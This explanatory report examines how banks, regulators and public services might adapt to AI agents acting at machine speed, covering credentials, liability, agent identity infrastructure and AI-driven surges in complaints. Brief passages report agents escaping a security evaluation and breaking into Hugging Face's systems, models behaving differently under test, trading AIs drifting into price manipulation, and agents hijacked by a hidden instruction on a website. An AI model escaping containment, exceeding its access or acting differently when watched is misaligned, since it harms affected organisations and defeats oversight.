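# Redesigning institutions for AI agents that act at machine speed

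## How institutions rely on human pace

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. Asked to book a flight, answer customers' emails or pay a month's bills, it works out the steps and carries them out on websites and in company systems. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from two older kinds of software. Agents act directly on the outside world, while chatbots deal only with their users. Agents can also adapt to loose instructions, while traditional programs need exact ones. For example, a payroll program pays whoever is on its list, but an agent told to "sort out the overdue invoices" has to work out which invoices are overdue and what to do about them.

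Agents can act at machine speed, which means too fast for anyone to review each act before it takes effect. The threshold depends on who is available to review. One manager can comfortably review ten payments a day, but no finance department can review ten a second. Software has worked at this speed for decades, for example in payroll runs and share trading, but mostly by following rules that someone wrote in advance.

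Nobody has a good count of the agents now in use. The nearest substitute is web traffic, and the most quoted figure comes from Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. In mid-2026, Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reported that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. That figure applies to requests for web pages. Across all web requests, TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* puts the bot share at about 35% for the third quarter of 2026. Much of the automated traffic is unrelated to agents. Among the crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, Weiss and colleagues found that 52% of requests were collecting material to train AI models. Cloudflare uses "agent" only for automation that acts on a person's behalf, usually in real time (Lee and Becker, *Your site,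 your rules*).

Agent-driven browsers still account for a small but fast-growing share of AI traffic. The security firm DataDome counted 58.2 million requests from them across its network in September 2026, up from 12.5 million in August, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). The same network received nearly 25 billion AI requests of all kinds during the quarter.

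### A payment to a supplier

Most of the terms used for controlling AI agents are older than the agents themselves, and an ordinary payment can introduce them. Suppose a building firm owes a timber merchant £4,000, and a clerk in the firm's accounts office is about to pay it.

The clerk logs in to the firm's online banking with a password and a code from a phone. This is authentication, which means checking that an actor is who or what it says it is. The password and code are credentials, as is the token that the bank's website then places in the browser so the clerk doesn't have to log in again on every page. A credential is any key, token or certificate that an actor presents to prove its identity or permission, and anyone who holds it can present it.

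The next step is authorisation, which means deciding whether an actor may take a particular action. The bank already knows whose login this is, and now checks what the firm allows that login to do. The clerk may pay up to £10,000 at a time to any supplier on an approved list, and a larger sum also needs a director's approval. The firm makes its own checks outside the bank's website, with the site manager confirming that the timber arrived and the clerk matching the invoice to the order.

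The bank also sets a rate limit, a cap on how many requests or transactions an actor may make in a given time. Each login can make up to 250 payments a day. At three minutes an invoice, the clerk would need twelve and a half hours to reach that limit.

The bank then takes £4,000 from the firm's account and sends it to the merchant's bank. If this is an instant transfer, the money arrives within seconds, and the firm can usually get it back only if the merchant agrees to return it.

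Finally, the bank stores the login, time, amount and payee, and the firm marks the invoice as paid and files it with the order and delivery note. Together these records form an audit trail, which lets people establish later who did what, when and under what authority. An auditor checking this payment next year can trace it to the clerk, and from the clerk to the director who set the £10,000 limit.

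Now suppose the clerk has 200 invoices to clear, logs in and hands the session over to an AI agent. All the formal checks still pass, because the credentials are genuine, every supplier is on the approved list, each payment is below £10,000, and 200 invoices is within the limit of 250. Arrangements like this are common. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identity. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys (strings of characters that a program presents in place of a password), and the rest let them inherit the credentials of human staff.

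What changes is everything the bank and the firm never had to check, because it was true of anybody who could log in.

### One login, one person

Institutions usually count people by counting something that stands in for a person. A free trial, for example, relies on each customer having one identity to sign up with, and it stops making commercial sense if one customer can sign up as fifty. Search Engine Journal observes that existing rules about whom a website serves were written for people who arrive one at a time.

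Websites have also long used the network connection to guess whether a visitor is a person or a bot, since home broadband suggests a person and a data centre suggests a bot. That guess fails for Meta's personal agent Muse, which became fully available in September 2026. Help Net Security reports that in DataDome's sample, 99.3% of Muse's requests came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure, yet their daily rhythm matched that of human activity. About 8.9% of the requests reached sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) makes the general point that agents act for millions of people, but the servers they contact can see only an intermediary.

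The bank's system shows one user for the building firm, but the clerk and the agent both act through that login. The clerk may still be logged in, correcting a supplier's account number while the agent is paying the old one. There may be more than two actors, since an agent can hand parts of the job to copies of itself. The bank's software cannot tell them apart.

Authentication is also less useful for predicting what an agent will do than what a person will do. When a bank confirms that it is dealing with a particular clerk, it can partly predict what will happen next, because people are fairly consistent from one hour to the next and the firm has known this clerk for years. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent can respond differently to identical inputs, and that a configuration change can alter its behavior between the check and the action. An agent acting under the clerk's nine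 o'clock login has also not been checked itself, since the login verified only the clerk.

### Effort keeps the numbers down

Asking for things takes time, which filters out some requests without anyone having designed it to. InfoCom's *Η Cloudflare βλέπει τα bots να περνούν μπροστά από τους ανθρώπους online* (2026) gives an example from shopping, where a person may visit five websites before buying something and an AI service may go through 5,000. These round numbers are illustrative, not measured, but the direction of the difference is hard to dispute. Shops never needed a rule about how much comparing a customer could do, because boredom already limited it.

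The same filter protects the building firm's suppliers. Say an invoice is £3 higher than the order. The clerk pays it, because a phone call to the supplier would cost more than £3 in wages. An agent told to pay only what the firm owes has no such reason to let it go, since one more email costs almost nothing. If a quarter of the 200 invoices contain small discrepancies, the suppliers receive 50 queries in a morning, where the clerk might have sent two or three about the largest discrepancies. Each query may be justified, but someone at the supplier still has to read it, look up the order and answer.

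The firm's permissions do not cover queries, because they deal with payments and a query moves no money. The bank's rate limit does not cover them either, since it also applies only to payments. The bank set that limit at 250, which a person could never reach in an ordinary working day, so it had never mattered whether the number was right. Public offices face the same problem of volume with claims and appeals, and have less freedom to turn valid ones away.

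### There is time to step in

Many controls work because harm takes time to build up. A cheque, for example, takes a day or more to clear, and until then the person who wrote it can tell the bank to stop it. Much routine office supervision also relies on this delay, as when a manager glances through the morning's payments or a colleague asks why the same name has come up twice.

In rough terms, the loss before anyone steps in is

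payments per hour × average value × hours until someone looks.

Institutions set the timing of their checks by habit, because the pace of work hardly changed. Suppose a building firm's clerk is given a list of 200 invoices that the firm already paid last month. The clerk starts at nine, and the manager reviews the payments at noon. At 20 payments an hour and £4,000 each, a clerk who noticed nothing would have sent out £240,000 in duplicate payments by then. A real clerk would probably have stopped much sooner, after recognising the third or fourth supplier.

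An agent that makes one payment every two seconds finishes the list in under seven minutes, and £800,000 has left the account by 9.07. The manager still finds the mistake at noon, too late to stop any of the payments. The total stopped at £800,000 only because the list ended. With a longer list, the agent would have reached the bank's cap of 250 payments, totalling £1 million, before 9.09.

The noon check was timed for a person doing the work. An agent may be better than a tired clerk at spotting a duplicate, and on most mornings the seven minutes would simply be a saving, but the check was there for the mornings when something went wrong. Otsuka and colleagues list the ability to take irreversible actions at machine speed as one of the differences between current agents and earlier scripts and bots. Speed and irreversibility make each other worse, because an agent can repeat a mistake many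 times before anyone notices, and none of those actions can be undone.

### Someone to hold liable

When something goes wrong, institutions expect to find a person or company behind it whom they can discipline, sue or prosecute, and they have built various systems to identify them. Chan and colleagues give the example of number plates, which together with a registry connect a car to a driver. Know-your-customer rules similarly require banks to verify who their customers are.

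The building firm's audit trail lists the clerk as the maker of 200 payments in seven minutes. An investigator would see at once that no person typed them. But because the bank's record holds only the login, the investigator would find it much harder to separate the agent's payments from any the clerk made by hand that morning, or to establish what the clerk had asked the agent to do. Chan and colleagues expect that, by default, an agent's actions on a service that requires a login will be attributable to the user. They add that a manager who reviews the agent's work, and the company that employs both the user and the manager, could bear some of the responsibility. The agent can bear none because it is not a legal entity.

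The law on how to divide the loss is unsettled. In April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents, but Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) argue that existing tort, liability, property and corporate law can already be used to hold someone accountable for what an agent does. The lack of a framework matters less in a case like this one, because the building firm is the bank's customer and has assets and an address the merchants know. The dispute would be among the clerk, the firm and perhaps the company that supplied the agent, and none of them would have much evidence.

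The expectation fails more seriously where there is no customer account to start from. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped an internal security evaluation and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Observer, *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web*, 2026). The trail eventually led back to OpenAI. Hadfield and colleagues warn that it might not have if a malicious operator had tried to hide or if the agents had had no human principal, and that people harmed by an untraceable agent have no recourse.

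## Why rebuilding institutions is proposed, and what the alternatives are

If an institution's checks work only because people are slow, few and easy to find, it can build new checks that don't depend on any of that. Several researchers and some regulators now favour doing so for AI agents. Their argument runs in four steps:

1. Agents will act widely and at machine speed.
2. Nobody can approve each of an agent's actions without giving up that speed.
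3. Making an agent well behaved neither assures the people it deals with nor settles who pays when it does harm.
4. Some of the protection therefore has to sit in the systems that agents act through, such as logins, payment networks and registries.

Chan and colleagues give the fullest version of this proposal. They use the term "agent infrastructure" for technical systems and shared protocols outside an agent that affect how it interacts with its surroundings. They compare it with road safety, which depends both on training drivers and on building roads with traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras.

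### How much agents already do

Hadfield and colleagues argue that the work is urgent. They cite the break-in at Hugging Face and Cloudflare's traffic figures, including a rise of more than 1,700% in requests from AI agents, and they say that the means to identify, track and control today's agents are still missing. Neither piece of evidence fully supports the claim of urgency. Such a large percentage rise can start from a very small base, and most requests to websites only read a page. The break-in does show that agents can cause serious harm, but agents that break into systems don't identify themselves first, so better containment at OpenAI would probably have done more to prevent it than any registry.

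Finance has better figures on what firms let agents do. The main source is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of those 105 (84 firms) had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, and 2% (about two firms) reported agents with broad autonomy.

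Most of the others do not plan to catch up with those two. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all forbid AI to decide trades by itself, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The survey relies on what firms say about themselves, and its 105 firms cannot represent the whole sector.

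Other counts differ, partly because "autonomy" has no fixed meaning. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. An agent that sends routine emails unprompted could count as autonomous in that survey but fall well short of "broad autonomy" in the Bank's. In Hong Kong, the securities regulator surveyed 20 large institutions and 78 of their affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that the regulator found 30% using agents and another 25% piloting them. Some of that use was related to trading.

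Consumers are also holding back, at least in financial services. Biometric Update's *Banks prepare for AI agents, but consumers hesitate to hand over control* describes a survey of 4,050 consumers and 450 financial providers in nine European markets. Among the providers, 95% planned to support applications from authorised agents. Only 15% of the consumers would trust AI to use their digital identity, and 6% would let it open a savings account from start to finish. Signicat, which commissioned the survey, sells digital identity services and so has an interest in the providers' responses. People seem more willing to delegate shopping. Hadfield and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy BCG in which 42% of consumers would let AI shop entirely on their behalf in at least one category of goods.

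Economists have reason to expect delay, because a firm that buys a new technology gains little until it has reorganised its work around it, which can take years. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners first had to change the layout of the buildings. Similarly, an accounts office may use an agent only to draft emails for a long time, even if the agent could run the office.

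But the institutions that would have to prepare are slow as well. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, makes this point in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares political institutions to Tolkien's talking tree Treebeard, who needs a full day to say hello. An institution also has little control over when it first has to deal with agents. Even if a bank deploys none, its customers' agents can still reach it through ordinary logins, and the survey's questions about a firm's own agents would miss them. The FCA has told firms to prepare for customers who use agents, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

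Agents are already common, at least in finance, but few there yet act without approval. This is a reasonable case for starting now, since changing a payment system takes years, but it doesn't support the idea that institutions have already lost control of their agents.

### Approving every action

Regulators often ask for a "human in the loop", a person who must approve an action before it takes effect. In *Agents of change*, a June speech to a European Central Bank forum, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that relying on this for all agent actions is "unlikely to be realistic". She added that the Bank's rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

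She gave no calculation, but a rough one is easy. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check a payment properly, they can check 120 an hour. The building firm's agent makes a payment every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour, so the firm would need 15 reviewers to keep up with it. With only one reviewer, the agent would have to work at the reviewer's pace. The ratio is likely to worsen as AI takes on longer tasks, which usually involve more actions for each instruction a person gives. Breeden cites measurements showing that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024.

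Many firms accept the slower pace today, as the October survey shows. Keeping a human in the loop is realistic where people still make and execute the decisions. Breeden's point applies to an institution that wants both machine speed and human approval.

A firm can also require human approval for only some of an agent's actions. Hong Kong's securities regulator wants controls in proportion to an agent's permissions and potential impact, and does not require a person to approve every output or action, HK01 reports. The building firm could let the agent pay anything under £5,000 and send the rest to the clerk. If that leaves 30 of the 200 invoices, the clerk can check them in 15 minutes.

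That leaves 170 payments that nobody checks. Each is small, but together they could come to almost £850,000. An approval threshold limits the size of a single mistake but not how often the agent repeats it, so the firm would also need a limit on the total, enforced by software that can keep up with the agent.

### What good behaviour leaves open

Suppose agents improved until each one faithfully followed its principal's instructions. The timber merchant now receives an order for £20,000 of oak on credit from an agent that claims to act for the building firm. The merchant cannot tell how the agent was trained or whether the building firm sent it. If the order turns out to be false, the merchant needs someone other than the agent to pursue. Chan and colleagues compare this with ride-sharing, where passengers will get into a stranger's car partly because the company has verified the driver's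 identity.

Agents that faithfully serve their principals can also cause trouble together. The agent that queries every £3 discrepancy does exactly what its principal wants, but the suppliers have to answer 50 emails. The effect could be larger in markets. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI programs that traded with one another could drift into manipulating prices without communicating, just by repeatedly responding to each other's moves. Breeden worries that agents responding in the same way to the same trigger could amplify market swings. Making each agent more obedient to its principal would not remove either problem.

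Even if agents became reliable, the merchant would still need some way to tell a reliable agent from an unreliable or dishonest one. If everyone knew that agents were reliable enough, the merchant would stop worrying, just as nobody demands a certificate from a pocket calculator. But the agent's own word is not enough to establish that. A test record would help, although Breeden points to evidence that some models behave differently under test than in real use. The claim that good behaviour is not enough is the best supported of the four, because it holds even if AI developers succeed completely.

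### Attribution, interaction and response

What follows is that something outside the agent has to help. Chan and colleagues sort the candidates by three functions.

Attribution links an action, or a fact about an agent, to that agent, its user or someone else who can answer for it. With attribution, the bank's record would show that an agent made the 200 payments and that it acted for the building firm. The tools include binding an agent to a legal identity, giving each running copy an ID, and certifying facts such as which software the agent can use or how much autonomy it has. A trusted third party could keep the legal identity private and release it only for legal action. Hadfield and colleagues have designed a registry of this kind.

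Interaction covers how agents deal with websites, people and each other. A website might offer agents a separate channel so it can treat their traffic differently from that of human visitors. An oversight layer lets someone, such as the clerk, intervene in an agent's actions. Chan and colleagues also include common protocols for agents to communicate and "commitment devices", which hold agents to their agreements.

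Response means detecting harm and putting it right. Its two tools are incident reporting and rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions. Rolling back £800,000 in instant payments to other people's banks would be much harder than reversing a changed entry in the building firm's own records, which would be simple.

The tools differ in how many organisations must adopt them before they become useful. An agent ID only helps if others recognise it, and a communication protocol only works if both sides use it. Chan and colleagues note that oversight layers and rollbacks can address an agent's malfunctions even if few others use them, so an organisation with little money might start there.

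These are all proposals, which Chan and colleagues support mostly by analogy with the internet. They observe that secure web connections made online payment possible on a huge scale, and suggest that tying agents to their users could similarly make people willing to deal with agents. That is plausible, but it leaves open which of these tools would work and what drawbacks they would have. Hadfield and colleagues warn that agent IDs could expose sensitive information about the people behind them, and that people may have to spend time proving that they are not agents.

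### Improving the agents instead

Working on the agents is attractive because one change can reach many of them at once. If a developer trains a model to refuse suspicious payments, every agent that runs on the new version improves, and thousands of banks don't first have to agree on a protocol. Such training can also prevent harm, whereas an audit trail only helps explain it afterwards.

Even supporters of redesign sometimes prefer changing how agents are trained to rebuilding institutions. Hadfield and colleagues worry that rogue agents could accumulate wealth in cryptocurrency, which lacks an identity layer and reversible transactions. They think extending identity checks across the whole economy would be onerous and hard to do evenly. They suggest that developers might instead train agents to refuse to handle cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to.

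Relying on an agent's training works only if its developer takes part and its users don't undo the training. Breeden says that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, may trail the best closed models by only four to eight months, and that users can breach their safeguards. A bank therefore cannot assume that an agent it deals with has had any particular training.

Chan and colleagues describe the two approaches as often complementary, and suggest that a certification scheme could warn others against dealing with agents that lack certain safeguards. Developers would then have a commercial reason to add those safeguards.

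### Slowing the frontier

If institutions take years to rebuild and AI improves in months, another response is to slow AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation covering the most advanced models: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a pace of development tied to safety.

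Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* describes a proposal under which approved testers and auditors could block an unsafe system from release, and a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build a more capable successor. Amodei compares this wait to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its own next model by at least six weeks and plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

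Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are large, and that developers can build it safely. Some critics want much stricter limits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

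Slowing development is the only response that gives everybody else more time. It also deals with dangers that no bank or benefits office could handle, such as a model that escapes its developer's control. But it does little about the agents already in use. The agent that paid the 200 invoices needed only software tools and a clerk's login, and it would keep paying invoices under Amodei's rules or Casar's ban. Ninety days is also short compared with how long a payment system stays in use.

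A government could do both. InfoCom reports that under Amodei's rules, companies would remain liable for harm they wrongfully cause even if they had met the new requirements.

### Applying the law that already exists

UK regulators mostly think the current rules are adequate. These rules are technology-neutral, meaning they apply to what a firm does, whatever tools it uses. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that the priority was to use existing powers fully, according to Legal 500. Later that month, the FCA and three other UK regulators said in a joint statement that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it. The competition regulator's guidance adds that a firm remains responsible for an agent it bought from someone else.

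This approach has considerable advantages. The rules are already in force, so nobody has to wait for a registry or a protocol. They also let firms choose how to control their agents. A bank that must cover the loss from a runaway agent has a strong incentive to find the cheapest control that works, and it probably knows its own systems better than a legislator does. Jonathan Hall, then an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in November that delegating work to others whose aims differ from one's own is an old problem with old remedies. He stressed governance, transparency and accountability, and did not call for new regulations.

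Breeden is less confident. She said in June that regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules are still sufficient, and named unresolved questions about agents, such as how a customer consents to many transactions at once and who bears the loss when one is wrong. Reuters' *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* (2026) described the speech as a potential shift, after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were enough. Hall's later speech suggests that the Bank has still not settled the question.

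Liability has a more basic weakness because it requires evidence and a defendant. An agent working through a clerk's login leaves little evidence, and if an agent can't be traced, there is nobody to sue. Liability also applies only after the loss, when the merchant has already shipped the oak.

For these reasons, the law tends to push firms towards redesign. The Paypers reports that the FCA holds firms and their senior managers responsible, and expects firms to work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what consents are in place and what the agent may do. Chan and colleagues group similar questions under attribution. The FCA has also said it will work with industry on a framework for agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. A regulator can consider existing duties sufficient and still find that firms need new tools to meet them.

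### Keeping agents out

An institution can also refuse to deal with agents. This policy is easy to announce and reverse, and it suits an organisation that cannot yet tell a good agent from a bad one. The FCA has asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments that an agent instructs. Hadfield and colleagues discuss an economy-wide version, which would restrict agents' access to payment systems and freeze accounts linked to rogue agents.

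A ban on agents is hard to enforce. The building firm's agent used a genuine login, so the bank took it for a clerk. Alan Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, expects capable agents to get past many of the defences that websites now use against bots, including CAPTCHA picture puzzles. Websites might respond by giving agents misleading content, but he doubts that this will work for long. A ban that an institution cannot enforce may be worse than none, because honest users will obey it and only disguised agents will remain.

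Even a ban that keeps agents out may have bad effects. Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits on payments could drive agents towards less regulated systems, especially cryptocurrency. A ban also turns away useful business. Chan expects many platforms to block some agents and admit others, such as those that want to buy something. A platform that does this needs a way to recognise the agents it admits, so it still has to build infrastructure.

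Exclusion makes more sense for particular actions. The banks and funds that forbid AI to decide trades still use it for other work. The building firm could likewise let an agent read invoices and prepare payments, while the bank requires a new code from the clerk's phone before any money moves. This would slow the firm only at the step where a mistake is hardest to undo.

### Who should build the new systems

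Chan argues that private companies can supply most of the infrastructure for agents, even though roads and the early internet protocols came largely from governments, because most of it makes the companies' products more valuable. People will pay for agents they can control, which gives developers a reason to offer spending limits, previews, undo buttons and permissions that a user can withdraw. Website owners want to avoid floods of unwanted content while still serving agents that bring business. Developers want their agents to work with everybody else's, and existing internet standards bodies can help them agree on how.

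Hadfield and colleagues similarly think that their ID proposal would need no new law or public body at first, and that industry could start from standards that already exist or are being prepared.

Chan thinks only one task clearly requires government, which is providing a way to check that an official ID is genuine when an agent presents it on someone's behalf. He considers this fairly cheap where digital IDs already exist.

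The case for relying on companies is weakest where one failure can harm many users at once. Chan gives the example of several businesses that use the same company's agent to manage their inventory. An attacker could hijack all of those agents by hiding one malicious instruction on a supplier's website. A customer choosing an agent has little reason to pay extra to reduce that shared risk, so developers have little reason to spend money on it. There is a precedent in finance, where the US created a council to monitor risks across its financial system only after the 2008 crisis, and its securities regulator standardised automatic trading halts after the 1987 crash.

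For most other problems, Chan recommends that governments watch before they act. Companies might set default spending limits too high, favour their own agents or make it hard for customers to switch. Consumer protection agencies could test for these problems, and governments could then bring companies together, regulate them or set up trusted institutions of their own. Chan saw no evidence yet of incompatible systems. Breeden treats incompatibility as a current risk in payments, where AI firms and payment systems are all developing their own protocols. The Bank is already leading a public-private partnership to design the UK's next retail payment system, which will include support for payments by agents.

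Chan acknowledges that the argument assumes companies respond fairly rationally to incentives, and that governments may lack the skill to do better. The argument also assumes customers can tell good controls from bad, and the October survey casts some doubt on that. Only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of the third-party AI systems they use, 凤凰网 reports, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances for the most important of those systems. These firms are banks and insurers with compliance departments. A building firm choosing an agent for its accounts office will know less, and the timber merchant who receives the agent's emails has no part in the choice.

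## Finding the services that agents could overload

Like the timber merchant, public offices can't choose which agents people use to write to them, and they are less free than a company to turn away valid requests. The first task in redesigning a public service is therefore to find out what has been keeping its workload down. Sometimes it is a rule, such as one application per person. Often it is friction, which is the time, money and effort it takes to use a service, whether intended or not.

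The civil courts in England and Wales are a good example. *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* (Tomlinson and Meers, 2026) quotes a lecture by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the judge who heads civil justice there. Vos said that the cost and availability of lawyers used to limit the number of claims, and that AI can now turn a mass of documents into an arguable claim for free. No law set that limit, so it can disappear without a change in the law.

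Tom Loosemore, a consultant, describes a smaller case in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*. He asked an agent whether the council tax band for his house was fair, and it replied that the band was higher than all his neighbours'. He stopped there but estimates that the agent could have gathered the evidence, written an appeal and submitted it for about 12p. At that price, an appeal that might save £200 is worth sending even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, as long as losing costs nothing.

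### What counts as flooding

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) calls this problem "agentic flooding" and defines it as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a government service. The definition excludes surges that the service handles comfortably and surges with other causes, such as a rise in unemployment.

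Flooding can be quantitative, with more requests arriving, or qualitative, with each request becoming longer or more complex. The two kinds can need different remedies, because a cap on the number of complaints doesn't limit the length of each one.

Schmitz and colleagues use "agent" broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots that can search the web, so they count cases where a person asks ChatGPT to write an appeal and then submits it by hand. Under a narrower definition that requires an agent to take the actions itself, most of the evidence so far is about chatbots, not agents.

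To explain why AI would raise demand, they borrow a list of three "administrative burdens" from research on public administration. Consider someone whose claim for a disability benefit has failed:

- Learning costs are the effort of finding out that an appeal is possible, what the rules mean and whether the person qualifies.
- Compliance costs are the work of writing the appeal, collecting medical records, getting through the website and meeting the deadlines.
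- Psychological costs are the strain of explaining the illness to one official after another and chasing a reply.

A chatbot already helps with the rules and the writing, and an agent that can use a browser, fetch files and remember the case could do most of the rest. *When AI floods government services* (2026), by the Dutch research institute TNO and Schmitz, adds that agents could make phone calls with a synthetic voice, or search a person's data for unclaimed benefits and apply for them automatically.

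Smaller changes than these have increased demand. Schmitz and colleagues cite a Boston app for requesting municipal services that led to 33% more reports. They also expect middlemen to use agents. Claims management companies already submit claims in bulk for a share of the payout.

### Eighty-four surges

To find out whether flooding is already happening, Schmitz and colleagues searched the same 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries. An AI model with web search listed 2,288 candidate services. AI models then gathered and criticised the evidence on 2,210 of them, and Schmitz reviewed the results by hand. To count, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make the service easier or less expensive to use, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI.

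Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions qualified. Officials said AI was involved in 58 of them, and only outside sources said so in the other 26. Requests had become more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, including 42 cases where both had happened.

In 87% of the cases, AI made it easy for people to produce text that sounded legally competent, and they did the rest themselves. The researchers found no sign yet of agents using government websites on their own. Some filings in Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, ran to more than 4,000 pages, and some of these courts attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI. Most users acted in good faith, but in Brazil some people applied for disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates.

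The study can't show how common flooding is or how much of any surge AI caused. Every case is in the dataset because somebody blamed AI, so dividing 84 by 2,288 does not give the share of services affected. The true number may well be higher, since officials can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter but not its help with a form that takes only numbers. Some officials may also have blamed AI wrongly. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and some surges began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

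Schmitz and colleagues reply that any other explanation would require officials in many countries and services to have made the same mistake independently. That is a fair point, but the officials are not very independent. They read the same news, and those in overstretched offices have some reason to blame a cause outside their control.

### Reports from the UK

The causes are hard to separate in the case of the Welsh public services ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies. In October 2025 the ombudsman told a committee of the Welsh parliament that the office had reached capacity and was queuing new cases, after a record 3,500 formal complaints in a year, up 10%. Haines reports in *Watchdog ‘stretched to limit’ amid deluge of complaints* that a colleague of the ombudsman named AI-written complaints as a concern. The office was asking for a 5.4% budget increase at the time.

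Shipton (2025), in *‘Staggering’ rise in Ombudsman complaints*, reports that new complaints had risen 43% since the year before the pandemic. Complaints about housing associations had doubled, while those about health boards had risen by 26%. Damp and mouldy housing, which the ombudsman was planning to investigate, might explain this gap, which a writing tool that anyone can use would not produce by itself.

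The Guardian has reported that complaints to UK public bodies have grown in number and length, and that many staff blame chatbots. TechRadar's summary of the report, *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'*, quotes a senior caseworker for a Labour MP as saying that half the office's emails are "some form of AI". One complaint ran to about 200 pages. The impressions of staff who read complaints all day are good evidence of extra work, but weaker evidence of how many complaints AI wrote.

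The best evidence that AI is writing freedom of information requests is their wording. The website foimonkey analysed UK requests and found that, by the first half of 2025, use of the sign-off "Yours sincerely" had risen 210% from its level before ChatGPT, and "To whom it may concern" 265%. Chatbots tend to use both phrases. The share of requests that kept the standard template had fallen to 86%. These changes are hard to explain without AI, but they don't show how many of the people who used it would have written anyway. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates such requests, says only that AI "may explain" the increase in requests that many authorities saw in 2025 (*Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*).

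Organised campaigns are easier to identify. The MJ, a magazine for council managers, reports that a confirmed AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to one planning application in Manchester.

Spikes in complaint numbers can have more ordinary causes than AI use, and these need to be checked. Rosenbaum's *Generative complaints* compares several UK ombudsmen. One of the most dramatic spikes, at the Pensions Ombudsman in mid-2023, came from a broken web form. People who could not complain while the form was down all complained once it was working again.

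The most relevant representative survey for putting such reports in proportion comes from American schools. Prothero (2025), in *Schools Are Fielding Complaints Generated by AI. How You Can Tell*, reports that 6% of educators were certain they had been the subject or recipient of an AI-written complaint, another 10% suspected it, and three-quarters knew of none. Among school district leaders, 19% were certain, so the complaints seem to reach senior staff more often. The survey is a year old, and the figures have probably risen since.

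The Economist's *How AI is breaking the British state* predicts that AI will overwhelm bureaucracies built for the post and the telephone. Schmitz and colleagues found only moderate strain and think operational collapse is unlikely. The British evidence so far fits their view better, since the offices are slow and short of money but still working. How long each office can keep working depends on its spare capacity.

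### How a small rise becomes a long queue

Suppose an office can decide 100 cases a day and receives 95. It has no queue. If demand rises by 5%, it receives just under 100 a day and still copes. If demand rises by 20%, it receives 114 and falls behind by 14 every day:

(114 − 100) × 250 working days = 3,500 cases.

A person who applies at the end of that year waits 35 working days, or seven weeks, before anyone opens the file. For comparison, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), which handles complaints about UK government departments and the NHS in England, already takes an average of 67 days to reach an assessment, according to PHSO's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape*. Hiring enough staff to decide 114 cases a day would stop the queue from growing but wouldn't shorten it. To clear it within the following year, the office would have to decide 128 a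 day, 28% more than it can now.

Longer cases have a similar effect. If the office still receives 95 cases a day but each takes 20% longer, it can decide only 83 a day, and nearly 3,000 pile up over the year. If both happen, the backlog is about 7,700, more than the two separate backlogs added together.

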